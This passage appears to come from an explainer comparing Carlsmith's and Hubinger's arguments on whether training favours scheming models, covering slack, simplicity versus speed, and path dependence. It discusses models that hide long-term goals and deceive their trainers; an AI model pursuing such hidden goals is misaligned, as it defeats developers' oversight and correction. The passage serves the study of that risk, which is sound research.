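Reinforcement learning is noisier than pretraining. If one kind of model succeeds on 50% of attempts and another on 49.9%, it takes about half a million attempts from each before the difference is as large as the typical random error. Carlsmith thinks that pretraining probably has less slack than reinforcement learning, and that longer training on more data could reduce slack. Scheming seems most likely to become possible in the later stages, where developers often stop early, so small advantages and disadvantages may have the least influence in the stages that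 matter most for whether a model schemes.

However, reducing slack doesn't bring models with equal reward to equilibrium. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants gold things in general, trained only where every gold thing is a coin. It gets exactly as much reward as one that wants gold coins, so even the most demanding training could produce either. A long run might therefore have little slack and still be far from that equilibrium. In that case, if extra reasoning lowers reward, the pressure against it would have had most of its effect, while the preference for simpler goals would have only begun to act.

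### Carlsmith's and Hubinger's verdicts

Carlsmith and Hubinger agree that scheming could result from a path-dependent run, but disagree about what long training would favour.

| | If the properties of finished models decide | If the path decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Schemers favoured, because simplicity outweighs speed | Schemers favoured, because turning early proxies into long-term goals is a short step |
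| Carlsmith | Non-schemers favoured, because extra reasoning costs more than a simpler goal saves | Scheming more likely, because a schemer's goal may take hold early and last |

Part of the disagreement is about what speed means. Hubinger says that in machine learning it is traditionally more of a hard limit, set by the size of the network, than a gradual preference. On that view, a schemer that fits within the limit is at no disadvantage for its extra reasoning. Carlsmith treats computation as a resource that the model could have used to get more reward, so every wasted step puts the schemer at some disadvantage. Carlsmith's view seems more plausible for a model that is short of capacity, and Hubinger's for one with computation to spare.

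Evidence that training doesn't converge should therefore affect Hubinger's and Carlsmith's arguments differently. It would weaken Hubinger's simplicity argument but not his argument about training paths, which also predicts deception. For Carlsmith, it would remove some of the pressure against schemers. That pressure is why he is more optimistic, in *Summing up*, about training with little slack.

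Carlsmith allows that the effects of simplicity and speed might both be too small to matter in practice. If so, how likely scheming seems depends mostly on what one believed before considering them and on what early training tends to produce.
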